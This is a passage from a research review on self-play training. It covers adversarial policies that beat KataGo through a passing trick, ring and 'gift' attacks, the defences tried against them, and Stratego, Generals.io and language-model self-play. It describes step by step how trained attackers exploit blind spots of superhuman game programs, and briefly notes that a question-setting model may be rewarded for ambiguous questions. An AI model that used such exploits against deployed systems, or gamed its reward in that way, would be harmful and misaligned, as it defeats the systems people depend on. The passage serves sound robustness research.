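1. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
2. Self-play programs usually search ahead on the assumption that the opponent thinks as they do. The attacker instead used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. This required running the network on chosen positions but not reading its weights.
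3. The attacker began with random weights, which would lose every game to the full KataGo. It therefore faced an older version first, then later versions, and then versions with more search, moving on whenever its win rate was high enough.

The first attack exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker secured one corner and left some stones scattered in the area KataGo controlled. KataGo passed too early, and the attacker then passed to end the game. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, but under the computer rules in use, the stones stayed on the board and KataGo got no points for the territory around them.

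With no search, KataGo lost 99.9% of these games, though training the attacker took only 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The weakness partly depends on a scoring rule that people seldom use, although KataGo had trained under it. The researchers easily fixed it by stopping KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result. This barely changed KataGo's strength. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired version.

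### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In the second attack, which uses no trick with the rules, the attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save its stones if it responded early, but it does not detect the threat until the attacker can capture the whole ring with its next move. KataGo usually loses the game after losing so many stones. A person who knows the basic rules can easily learn to spot the threat.

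| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| With the passing repair | No search | 100% |
| With the passing repair | 4,096 | 96% |
| Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original | 10 million | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps because looking far enough ahead reveals the capture, but the attacker still won at least half of its games even at 10 million visits. A likely reason is that the network guides the search, so if the network rates the ring as safe, few visits go to the moves that would reveal the capture.

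The attacker fails the third-party test badly because it loses to most amateurs. Its attack does work on other superhuman Go programs without further training, so using those programs as the third parties would have been misleading. Wang and colleagues also report that human experts learned the strategy and consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The strategy is narrow in that it is useless against people, but it works on a whole family of programs.

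The attack used up to 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. This was far more than the passing attack used, but much less than building a better Go program by the usual method would take. Wang and colleagues also compare it with an attack by Timbers and colleagues on a copy of AlphaZero. That attack won 90% of games when the program played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits, so the problem is unlikely to be unique to KataGo.

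Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so the three form a cycle. All three play to win, whereas the players in the enormous cycles that Czarnecki and colleagues constructed for Go lose on purpose. If these were the only three players, the researchers' clustering method would put an amateur and KataGo in the same cluster.

This result counts against the advice, drawn from the spinning-top hypothesis, that strong agents need little variety in their opponents. KataGo was superhuman for much of its training, yet self-play did not expose a mistake that amateurs can exploit once someone shows them how. Wang and colleagues see the result as evidence against the hypothesis itself, which predicts that cycles become rare at KataGo's level. But a single cycle does not refute a claim about how common cycles are, and a version of KataGo that defended its rings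 would beat all three players in the cycle.

### Three attempts at a repair

Go should be a good setting for building a program without such weaknesses, because it has few legal moves compared with the ways of altering an image or a sentence, Go programs are far better than people, and the weakness is easy to describe. For these reasons, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They wanted a program that would not make losing mistakes that people avoid, and that an attacker could not beat reliably without a great deal of computation.

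KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions that contained a threatened ring, and this share rose to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more examples. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But when the researchers trained that attacker further against the new version, the attacker soon began to win again.

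They also found a "gift" attack, in which the attacker sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one in return. That capture would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid, so KataGo cannot make it, and a group of the attacker's that had seemed dead comes back to life. The attack works even though KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by the repetition rule. The attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much computation as KataGo. The attack was less effective when KataGo searched more.

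In February 2024, the developer added positions from the latest attacks to the training games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which formed larger and longer rings and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played the attacker in 18% of its training games, a far larger share than in the first defence, and played itself in the rest.

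| KataGo version | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, added positions | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, added positions | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, added positions | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, added positions | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final attacker of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
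| After nine rounds | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

Judged by the usual test of playing against earlier opponents, both sides of the arms race made progress rather than cycling. With at least 16 visits, each new KataGo typically beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones, and each new attacker could typically beat all the earlier versions of KataGo.

The last attacker in the table exposed a weakness which that test had missed. It started from an early version of Wang and colleagues' attacker that did not yet use rings, and it never played against the first eight improved versions of KataGo. With less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the final KataGo, it still found a ring attack that won 81% of games. The arms race had produced historical progress, meaning progress against past opponents, but it had not made KataGo safe from new ones.

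The attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it. People find all of these variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo seems to have learned particular examples instead of the general rule that a surrounded ring needs liberties like any other group. The defences had some value. Attackers had won 97% of games against the original program at 4,096 visits, but they did much less well against the retrained versions when those searched deeply.

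The third defence replaced the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring points. Such a network might have difficulty judging a shape that closes on itself. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It was the first Go program of this type to reach professional level, but ring attacks beat it too.

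Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself because they ruled out the network's design. A program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that deliberately builds and attacks a ring. It can then learn a way of judging groups that works in all its own games but fails on rings. They argue by elimination, because both designs learned through self-play and they had no comparable program trained another way.

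### Aiming for equilibrium

If self-play causes these weaknesses, one possible remedy is to train agents toward a Nash equilibrium. An agent that reached an exact equilibrium would have no weakness for an attacker to find. In fictitious play, only the average policy approaches an equilibrium. DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, uses a method designed to make the latest policy converge to one.

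In Stratego, each player arranges pieces whose ranks are hidden from the opponent and tries to capture the other side's flag. DeepMind (2022) explains that methods for games with open information, such as AlphaZero, do not carry over easily because players must bluff and guess. Poker methods do not carry over either, since a game of Stratego can last hundreds of moves.

DeepNash learns through self-play with a modified reward. *Regularisation* here means a penalty that keeps a new policy close to a reference policy. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the reward for a player who takes action a while the opponent takes action b is

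r(a, b) − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η log(π′(b) / π′_ref(b))

Here r is the ordinary reward, π is the player's policy, π′ is the opponent's, and the subscript "ref" marks the two reference policies. Each time a player takes an action that its policy chooses more often than its reference policy does, it loses some reward and the opponent gains the same amount, so the modified game is still zero-sum. The number η sets the size of this penalty.

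Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes the method as a repeated three-step process:

1. Add the penalty to the game, using the current reference policy.
2. Train in this modified game until the policies settle.
3. Make the resulting policy the new reference, and begin again.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why this helps. Suppose both players start with a reference policy of 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, and η is 0.2. The policies settle when the probability of each action is proportional to π_ref(a) × e^(u(a)/η), where u(a) is the action's average payoff against the opponent. Solving this for three rounds gives:

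| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.30 |
| After round 1 | 32.6% | 38.6% | 28.8% | 0.06 |
| After round 2 | 31.6% | 34.6% | 33.8% | 0.03 |
| After round 3 | 33.0% | 33.1% | 33.9% | 0.01 |

The penalty stops the players from cycling through pure strategies in response to each other, so each round ends at a stable mixture. That mixture differs from the original game's equilibrium because it is biased toward the reference policy. Replacing the reference after each round reduces this bias further. The latest policy approaches a probability of one third for each action, so averaging over past policies is unnecessary.

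In Stratego, training cannot solve each round exactly. According to *Stratego Master*, DeepNash trained for a fixed number of steps before updating its reference, and its developers stopped when the reference no longer changed. That is in theory a sign of equilibrium, but a neural network can also stop changing because its training games no longer contain anything new, even if it would play badly in positions those games never reach.

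DeepNash won 97.1% of 800 games against the strongest Stratego programs on Gravon, an online games site. It also won 84% of its games against human experts there and ranked third in April 2022. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* quotes the former world champion Vincent de Boer, who expected it to do very well at a world championship. The win rates and ranking come from games against existing players, so they show that DeepNash plays well but don't show how exploitable it is.

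It is also unclear how much regularisation would have helped KataGo. The penalty prevents cycling, but KataGo's problem was that it seldom met a certain type of position in training. An exact equilibrium would cover those positions, because an opponent could steer the game towards them, but an approximate one might not. The penalty also discourages the policy from abandoning unusual moves completely, but building and capturing a ring takes many such moves in the right order, which a program is unlikely to make by chance.

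### Ataraxos and the evidence from matches

Ataraxos is the first Stratego program to beat the best human players by a wide margin. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues trained it for a few thousand dollars (*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, 2025), whereas earlier attempts cost millions and fell short of the top players. It combines self-play with a search during play that accounts for hidden information. Zewe reports that the research appeared in *Nature* on 30 September 2026 and that the system also outperformed top players in other strategy games (*This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, 2026).

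Ataraxos played a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and 15 Dutch national titles. It won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Margins between leading human players are normally very small because even the best have to take risks, according to the team's game archive, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. Ataraxos did not adapt during the series. Niemeijer knew this and could look for weaknesses from game to game, which De Boer considered a large handicap for the program.

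This makes the match a better test than games against a series of strangers, because one expert had time to search for a counter. The expert did not find one that worked repeatedly, but 20 games is a tiny search compared with the millions of time steps or thousands of processor-hours used for the attacks on the humanoids and KataGo. The score shows how Ataraxos did against one excellent player, and a trained attacker might do better.

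A Go program can beat very strong opponents and still lose to a much weaker one. ELF OpenGo, an earlier program, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo and later became much stronger, but still lost 97% of its games against an attacker that amateurs can beat.

It is also unclear whether superhuman play in hidden-information games requires a special method for reaching equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues, including Sokota and three other members of the Ataraxos team, had already found no advantage for such methods in their exact comparisons.

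*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) gives a larger-scale example from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players cannot see the whole map. The researchers trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors, using plain policy-gradient self-play with a reward only for winning or losing. The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder and beat the two strongest human players, by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18.

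The agent played best when it used a moving average of its weights from recent training rather than the newest ones. This resembles fictitious play, although averaging a network's weights is not the same as averaging its behaviour. The longer of the two matches lasted 256 games, which makes it a much larger test of repeated play than Niemeijer's 20 games. The human won about a quarter of them, which could reflect luck and hidden information as easily as a weakness in the agent. A rise in the human's win rate over the match would point to a weakness.

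*Nash Policy Gradient* (2025) describes another method that repeatedly updates a regularising policy, and evaluates it differently in small and large games. On small benchmark games, it was no more exploitable than earlier methods of the same general type. On Battleship and no-limit Texas hold'em, the evidence is a higher Elo rating, which would not reveal a counter-strategy that no player in the pool uses.

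A trained attacker, like the one Wang and colleagues used on KataGo, might find a narrow strategy that beats a stronger agent. The Ataraxos team has put code online, which may let other researchers try this with Stratego.

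## Whether skills learned against opponents transfer to other tasks

An agent can be general in three ways. It can beat new opponents in the same game, cope with a changed version of that game, such as a bigger arena, or do better at a different task, which researchers call transfer. KataGo's trouble with rings was a failure of the first kind. One kind of generality does not imply the others. The best Core War programs in *Digital Red Queen* beat most of the human-written programs they had not faced before, but they can't do anything other than fight in Core War.

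The evidence for transfer is weak in physical games and stronger in language models. Agents trained in hide-and-seek did slightly better than other agents on three of five new tasks. A language model that played three simple games against itself raised its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%, but the gain in a later re-run was less than half as large. Few of these experiments can separate the effect of competition from the effect of more practice or more varied practice.

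### Changed versions of the game

Baker and colleagues tested their hide-and-seek agents in unfamiliar arenas without further training. The agents had trained with one to three hiders and two ramps. With four to six hiders, or with three or four ramps, the hiders' reward fell only gradually. Extra boxes made even less difference.

Some of that fall was unavoidable, because each extra hider is another one the seekers might spot and each extra ramp takes time to lock. But the hiders' reward also depends on the seekers, who faced the same unfamiliar arena. If both teams played worse, the reward could stay about the same, so this test may understate how much skill the agents lost.

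Varied arenas probably helped the hide-and-seek agents transfer their skills, since the walls and objects changed from game to game. The penalty kickers always trained with the ball in one place, and they failed when it started elsewhere. They had also learned against opponents, so competition alone did not prepare them for a changed setting.

Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes MAESTRO, a method that varies the opponent and the arena together. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a store of arenas where the learner seems to score well below what is possible (high regret). The learner trains on these pairs of opponent and arena. Over time, the arenas in a laser-tag game gained more walls, and the tracks in a racing game gained more sharp turns. Samvelyan tested the agents on human-designed laser-tag levels and Formula 1 tracks, none of which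 had appeared in training.

In Samvelyan's examples, choosing the hardest opponent and the hardest arena separately did not give the hardest pair. A weakness can depend on the combination of opponent and arena, so varying only the opponents may never expose it.

### Five tests for hide-and-seek agents

Baker and colleagues tested for transfer by designing five single-agent tasks with the same controls and types of object as hide-and-seek. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with an agent that started from random weights and with a novelty-seeking agent that had trained without opponents.

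| Task | What the agent has to do | Result for the hide-and-seek agent |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agent |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it must discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both |
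| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as the agent with random weights, but slightly slower to learn |

In the last four tasks, the researchers reset the final layer of the agents' networks and then continued training the agents. In object counting, they instead froze the network and trained only a small add-on to read the answer from the agent's memory, so this task tested what the agent already kept track of.

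The differences were small, and most of the averages come from three training runs. The most surprising result was on the shelter task, where an agent that had never built anything learned to enclose a cylinder slightly faster than hiders that had built forts in hundreds of millions of games.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were entangled, which made it hard for further training to separate one from the rest. A hider may be able to build a fort only within the full game, with seekers nearby and a preparation phase running. On this account, the three successes came from reusing the network's learned representation of its surroundings, while success on the other two tasks would have required reusing skills such as building. The explanation fits shelter construction better than object counting, which did not involve handling objects and tested only what the network represented.

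If escalation builds general ability, agents from later phases should do better on the tests. Baker and colleagues tested agents from all six phases and found this pattern only in memory and navigation. In lock and return, scores rose with each phase, and agents from the last phase scored 20% higher than those from the first.

On object counting, by contrast, agents from the first phase, when seekers only chased hiders, did much better than both comparison agents and agents from every later phase. The agents lost this ability with further training, possibly because chasing requires a seeker to remember hiders that have just gone behind a wall, which matters less once the hiders sit in a fort. Performance on the two construction tasks varied little between phases, and agents that had not yet learned to use any tool did about as well as those that had.

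Even the gain in memory may not be due to competition, because the later agents had also played far more games. The novelty-seeking agents show that practice without an opponent can transfer, but the outcome depended on what the researchers counted as new. The agents rewarded only for new box positions handled objects best. They did better than the others on three of the five tasks but worse at object counting, so the tasks seem to measure several separate abilities.

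### Sumo wrestlers in the wind

Bansal and colleagues found clearer transfer in a narrower test. They left a sumo-trained humanoid alone in the ring, set its information about the opponent to zero, and hit it with gusts of simulated wind, which it had not encountered in training. They compared it with a humanoid that had learned to walk without an opponent.

Each trial lasted at most 500 time steps. After 50 calm steps, a gust struck every 50 steps and faded by 10% per step. The table gives the average number of steps before the agent fell or left the ring, with the standard deviation over 200 trials:

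| Force of the gust | Sumo agent | Walking agent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 ± 146 | 179 ± 54 |
| 300 | 327 ± 150 | 139 ± 42 |
| 400 | 247 ± 143 | 116 ± 32 |
| 500 | 181 ± 114 | 103 ± 23 |
| 600 | 123 ± 57 | 95 ± 20 |

The sumo agent lasted longer at every strength, but its lead shrank from 193 steps to 28. Results varied so widely that either agent could easily last longer in a single trial, but over 200 trials the averages are too far apart to be due to chance. However, the test compared only one sumo agent with one walking agent, and retraining either might have narrowed the gap.

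The walking agent is also a poor substitute for an agent that learned without competition. The sumo agent had practised staying upright while being pushed, because a wrestler loses if it falls. The walking agent had practised moving forward, and the researchers blew the wind along its direction of travel. An agent trained alone to stand while a program pushed it at random might have done as well as the wrestler. The wind test therefore shows that balance learned in sumo is useful elsewhere, but the agent may not have needed an opponent to learn it.

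### XLand and robots

In its 2021 XLand project, DeepMind tried to produce general agents by varying the worlds and goals as well as the opponents. A program generated simulated 3D worlds and the goals of the games in them. Some games were competitive, some were cooperative and some had only one player. Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games. The agents could then score, without further training, in nearly all of the new games that the program generated to test them. They could also play versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

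This was much broader than anything in the hide-and-seek tests. But the worlds, goals and other players all varied together, so the result supports varied practice in general, and opponents were one source of that variety.

More recent work on robots has the smaller aim of reusing movements learned in a contest. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to play sumo, fencing, air hockey and boxing against their own past versions. Each robot had two policies. The first observed the whole game and chose one of five or six skills every ten time steps. The second observed only the robot's own body and turned the chosen skill into movement. This second policy earned extra reward when another network could identify which skill it was using, which kept the skills distinct.

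After training, people took over from the first policy and chose the skills with a keyboard. They steered the four-legged sumo robot through a maze, used it to push a cube, and steered the boxing humanoid through another maze. The training games had no walls or cubes, and the tests ran in a different physics simulator. Five people, two of whom co-wrote the study, each made five attempts at every task after at most five minutes of practice. They succeeded in at least 84% of attempts on each task.

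The people did the planning, so only the movements transferred. The study did not test skills from other training methods on the mazes or the cube. It did compare how varied its skills were with those from three methods that use no game and reward skills mainly for differing from one another. Based on an AI model's descriptions of videos of the skills, the game-trained skills were about twice as varied for the four-legged robot and the humanoid. This suggests that having a goal helps, but a task without an opponent could also provide one. Rho and colleagues add that a game teaches only the skills it demands, and that boxing is unlikely to teach a humanoid to handle objects delicately.

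Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) reports that a simulated humanoid learned football by playing recent versions of itself, with scoring as its only objective. By the company's account, it learned to dribble, shield the ball and tackle. After the policy had played for 140 simulated years, the company moved it to a real humanoid and had it play a match.

The account includes no scores or comparisons with other training methods. Moving from the simulator to the robot changed the setting but not the task. Skild AI also started from a model trained on sources such as human videos and remote-controlled robots, so the robot's skills did not come from self-play alone. The company says it is extending the approach to everyday tasks but reports no results for them yet.

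### Language models that play against themselves

A language model may have a better chance of transferring what it learns, because it can write out its reasoning in much the same way for a game and a maths problem. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, a game in which two players trade resources they value differently. Each model played both sides and reasoned in writing before each move. Each side earned 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

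Some seats in a game are better than others. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, for example, so a win from that seat says less about how well the model played. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average result, b, for each seat in each game. After a game with result R, it calculates

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

A = R − b

and uses A as the advantage in the policy-gradient update. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 updates, and its maths score fell from 35% to 12%.

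Liu and colleagues then tested the models on six maths benchmarks, a set of graduate-level science questions and a test covering many subjects. The games had contained no questions of this kind. The table gives the average scores, including those of models that learned by imitating games instead of playing them:

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
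| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The first three are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little training in following instructions. They gained between 8.0 and 10.5 percentage points. The other two, which had already been trained to follow instructions or had learned to reason from a stronger model's examples, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play may therefore have brought out abilities that ordinary later training also brings out.

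The results on games suggest the same thing. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 18.7% of games on average across the three training games and three new ones. After self-play it won 59.5%, but an instruction-tuned model with no self-play training won 57.6%. In a new dice game called Pig Dice, the base model won 0.2% of games, while models that had trained on any one of the three games won at least 97.6%. The jump was this large whichever game the models had trained on, so the base model probably had trouble giving valid moves at all.

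Strategy escalation probably doesn't explain most of the benchmark gain. Training on Kuhn poker alone brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, which accounts for 9.4 of the 10.5 points gained. A hand of Kuhn poker uses three cards and lasts at most three actions, so players have very little room to develop more advanced strategies.

### What the controls rule out

Liu and colleagues tested whether self-play mattered by training the model against several other opponents instead of a copy of itself. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random, so playing games for a reward was not enough by itself in this case. This is a useful control because earlier research had suggested that even random rewards can improve some models by strengthening habits they already have.

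Training against a fixed language model helped at first, but the improvement levelled off. The learner's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 0% after 16 updates to 37.5% after 128 and 62.5% after 384. In self-play, the model won 50.9% to 52.3% of games against its version from 16 updates earlier. Liu and colleagues conclude that the learner could exploit the fixed opponent's unchanging habits but had to keep developing its reasoning in self-play.

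The win rates alone do not support this reading. A learner that is improving at a game also wins more against a fixed opponent, and self-play win rates stay near one half whether or not the players improve. The fixed opponent was also much too strong at the start, so the experiment may show the value of an evenly matched opponent rather than of one that keeps improving.

The imitation models were trained on 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself. They had no opponent and no reward, yet the smallest gained about half as much as it did through self-play. The larger model's written reasoning may have taught them something beyond the games. The rest of the self-play gain could have come from competition, or simply from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts instead of another model's.

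The study did not include models trained by reinforcement learning on cooperative games or solo puzzles, which could have separated these two explanations. Liu and colleagues mention another project, ViGaL, in which a model that trained alone on visual games also improved at maths. This kind of transfer therefore does not require an opponent, though an opponent may still add to it.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 classify 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions to look for reasoning habits that might have carried over. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which is unsurprising because few maths problems call for it. The same habits therefore appear in both places, but the model did not necessarily learn them in the games, since dividing a problem into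 cases is common in the mathematical writing a language model is trained on before it plays any games.

### A re-run with smaller gains

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, ran SPIRAL's published code again on Qwen3-4B-Base and compared it with their own extension of the method:

| Benchmark | Before training | SPIRAL, re-run | STRATAGEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 65.8% | 71.0% | 76.0% |
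| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| Minerva Math | 24.3% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Average of the eight benchmarks | 33.1% | 37.5% | 43.3% |

SPIRAL's average gain was 4.4 points instead of 10.5, and half of that gain came from Minerva Math. On the two competition tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, the model did no better than before or slightly worse.

The re-run is weaker evidence against SPIRAL than it appears from the table. AIME 2024 has 30 questions and AMC 2023 has 40, so the drop from 50% to 45% on AMC is only two questions. Liu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each question on these tests, while the re-run appears to have used only one, since its scores are round numbers. Feng and colleagues report about 30 hours of processor time for a training run, compared with about 200 hours on faster processors in the original study, so less training may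 partly explain the smaller gain.

STRATAGEM keeps the same games and the same self-play but changes which games the model learns from. GPT-4 reads the model's reasoning and gives it two scores. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is. Listing the possible cases and their expected payoffs scores high, while a rule of thumb about kings and queens scores low. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts during the game. The new advantage is

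A × φ + 0.2ψ

Winning by rules of thumb therefore has little effect on the model. The average over the eight benchmarks was 40.8% with φ alone and 43.3% with ψ added.

This is one of the few comparisons that holds competition constant, because both methods train on the same three games against the same kind of opponent. The additional 5.8 points came from using GPT-4 to score the reasoning. Winning alone does not show whether the reasoning is useful elsewhere or is just a trick that works in poker. Feng and colleagues did not test GPT-4's scores without a game, so it is unclear how much self-play contributed to STRATAGEM's result.

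### When one model sets problems for another

The term self-play also covers systems whose two players have different jobs. In *SPICE* (2025), one language model plays both roles. It reads a document and writes a question about it as the Challenger, then answers the question eight times as the Reasoner. The Reasoner is rewarded for being right, while the Challenger's reward depends on how much the eight results vary.

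This is not a zero-sum contest. Suppose the Reasoner earns the share of its answers that are correct, p. In a zero-sum version, the Challenger would earn −p and would do best by asking questions that nobody could answer. If it instead earns the variance, p(1 − p), it does best when the Reasoner succeeds half the time:

| Correct answers out of eight | Reasoner's reward | Challenger's reward if zero-sum | Challenger's reward from variance |
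|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

When the Reasoner gets more than half of its answers right, a harder question helps the Challenger and hurts the Reasoner. Below half, an easier question helps both. The Challenger is partly a rival and partly a teacher, much like the teacher that Kanitscheider and Edwards added to hide-and-seek. Because the players' interests do not always conflict, the guarantees that fictitious play offers in zero-sum games do not apply.

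The Challenger's role is to supply suitable practice, which it can do without learning. One comparison system in *SPICE* uses a fixed, larger model to write the questions while only the Reasoner learns. The documents also add variety that neither player has to invent. Any gain from a system like this can be credited to a good supply of problems at least as easily as to competition.

Rewarding variance can also favor ambiguous questions, which can split the answers evenly and earn the Challenger full reward even though the Reasoner learns nothing from them. The method of checking answers therefore matters. Absolute Zero, an earlier system, uses only programming tasks and checks answers by running the code. In R-Zero, the model invents questions without any documents, so an error the model makes in both roles is less likely to be detected.

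## Whether the pressure to improve runs out

Self-play pressures an agent to improve because its opponent improves along with it, but this pressure can stop producing new ability. It can disappear when the players solve the game, fade when one side stops supplying useful tasks, or continue without progress when the players cycle. Changing the environment during training has postponed these limits but not removed them. Some safety arguments also assume that endless pressure would produce agents that endlessly seek advantage, a separate claim with much less evidence.

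### The argument and its defenders

The full argument has four premises:

1. A matched opponent always leaves an agent something to learn.
2. Every successful strategy sets the opponent a new task.
3. Meeting new tasks takes more general ability.
4. The game has no ceiling, so there is always a better strategy to find.

If all four are true, competitive training presses for ability without limit.

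Bansal and colleagues come closest to claiming that an agent can always learn from an evenly matched opponent. They write that an opponent of similar strength provides the right challenge "no matter how weak or strong an agent is", and that this makes learning as fast as possible and keeps the agent from getting stuck.

Leibo and colleagues explain how one player's strategy becomes a task for the other. When one player changes strategy, the other's old policy loses value, so that player tries new behaviour just by following its reward. They call this "exploration by exploitation". But they expect complexity to grow only under certain conditions.

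Baker and colleagues argue that an agent that has solved a fixed task has "little room to improve", whereas agents competing in a rich physical world might eventually learn an unbounded number of skills that matter to people.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that any superhuman intelligence must be able to keep making discoveries. They count self-play among the methods that do this within a single game, but do not expect it to produce general ability. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is one of their examples of an open-ended but narrow system, since self-play in Go cannot by itself lead to science that combines several fields.

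### Solved games, equilibria and cycles

Tic-tac-toe is a simple counterexample. Two players who make no mistakes always draw, so every result equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the weights stop changing. The players are equally good, yet neither has anything left to learn. (The earlier p(1 − p) argument assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss.)

At the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, players still win and lose individual games, but each move's advantage averages out to zero, so the updates are only noise.

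Leibo and colleagues expect self-play to approach equilibrium in small games, but they think it can keep producing innovations in games as large as Go and chess. Perfect strategies exist for these games too, so improvement has a ceiling, but it may be too far away to matter in training. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, rediscovered several standard sequences of moves that human experts use, then dropped some of them for new variations. AlphaZero stopped playing some chess openings that it had favoured in the middle of training. Leibo and colleagues presume that the programs dropped these strategies because they had proved inferior. But a strategy can also fall out of use because the current opponent has a good answer to it, so its disappearance alone does not prove progress.

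Self-play can also fail to create pressure to improve when there is still plenty to learn. KataGo became superhuman without learning to defend its rings of stones, because the copies it played against in training seldom attacked them.

In a cycle, by contrast, the pressure never ends, but each task the players set each other is new only compared with the one before it.

Training against past opponents is the usual remedy for cycles, but it can also weaken the pressure to improve, because each new opponent changes the task less as the pool grows. Kumar and colleagues expected this effect in their Core War experiments.

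The environment can also limit improvement. Baker and colleagues call the strategy space of hide-and-seek "inherently bounded". In other cases, the limit may be the learner's capacity. Leibo and colleagues describe a theory of human evolution in which social competition favoured ever cleverer individuals until anatomy prevented brains from growing larger. A neural network with a fixed number of weights may face a similar limit.

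### Levelling off in language models

Self-play with language models often stops helping after a few rounds. In *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, smaller models typically peaked around the third of five rounds. A larger model was still improving at the end, but five rounds are too few to show whether it would have levelled off.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports a similar plateau after the third of six rounds. It interprets the type of self-play it studies as a form of imitation. An imitator has little to gain once it matches its examples, so this plateau is weaker evidence about games in which the opponent keeps improving.

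*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives models many attempts at each problem to test whether self-play adds new abilities. It concludes that self-play models are limited by the model they started from. On this view, training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

Cycles appear here too. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), many systems check that their practice problems vary within a batch but don't compare them across rounds, so old types of problem can return. They also measure variety by wording, so two problems that require the same reasoning can count as different.

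In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of these plateaus in much longer runs. They trained a model with 7 billion weights to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. One copy of the model, the Solver, attempted the proofs. Another, the Conjecturer, wrote an easier practice problem for each statement that the Solver had not yet proved. The Conjecturer received the highest reward for problems that were hard but solvable.

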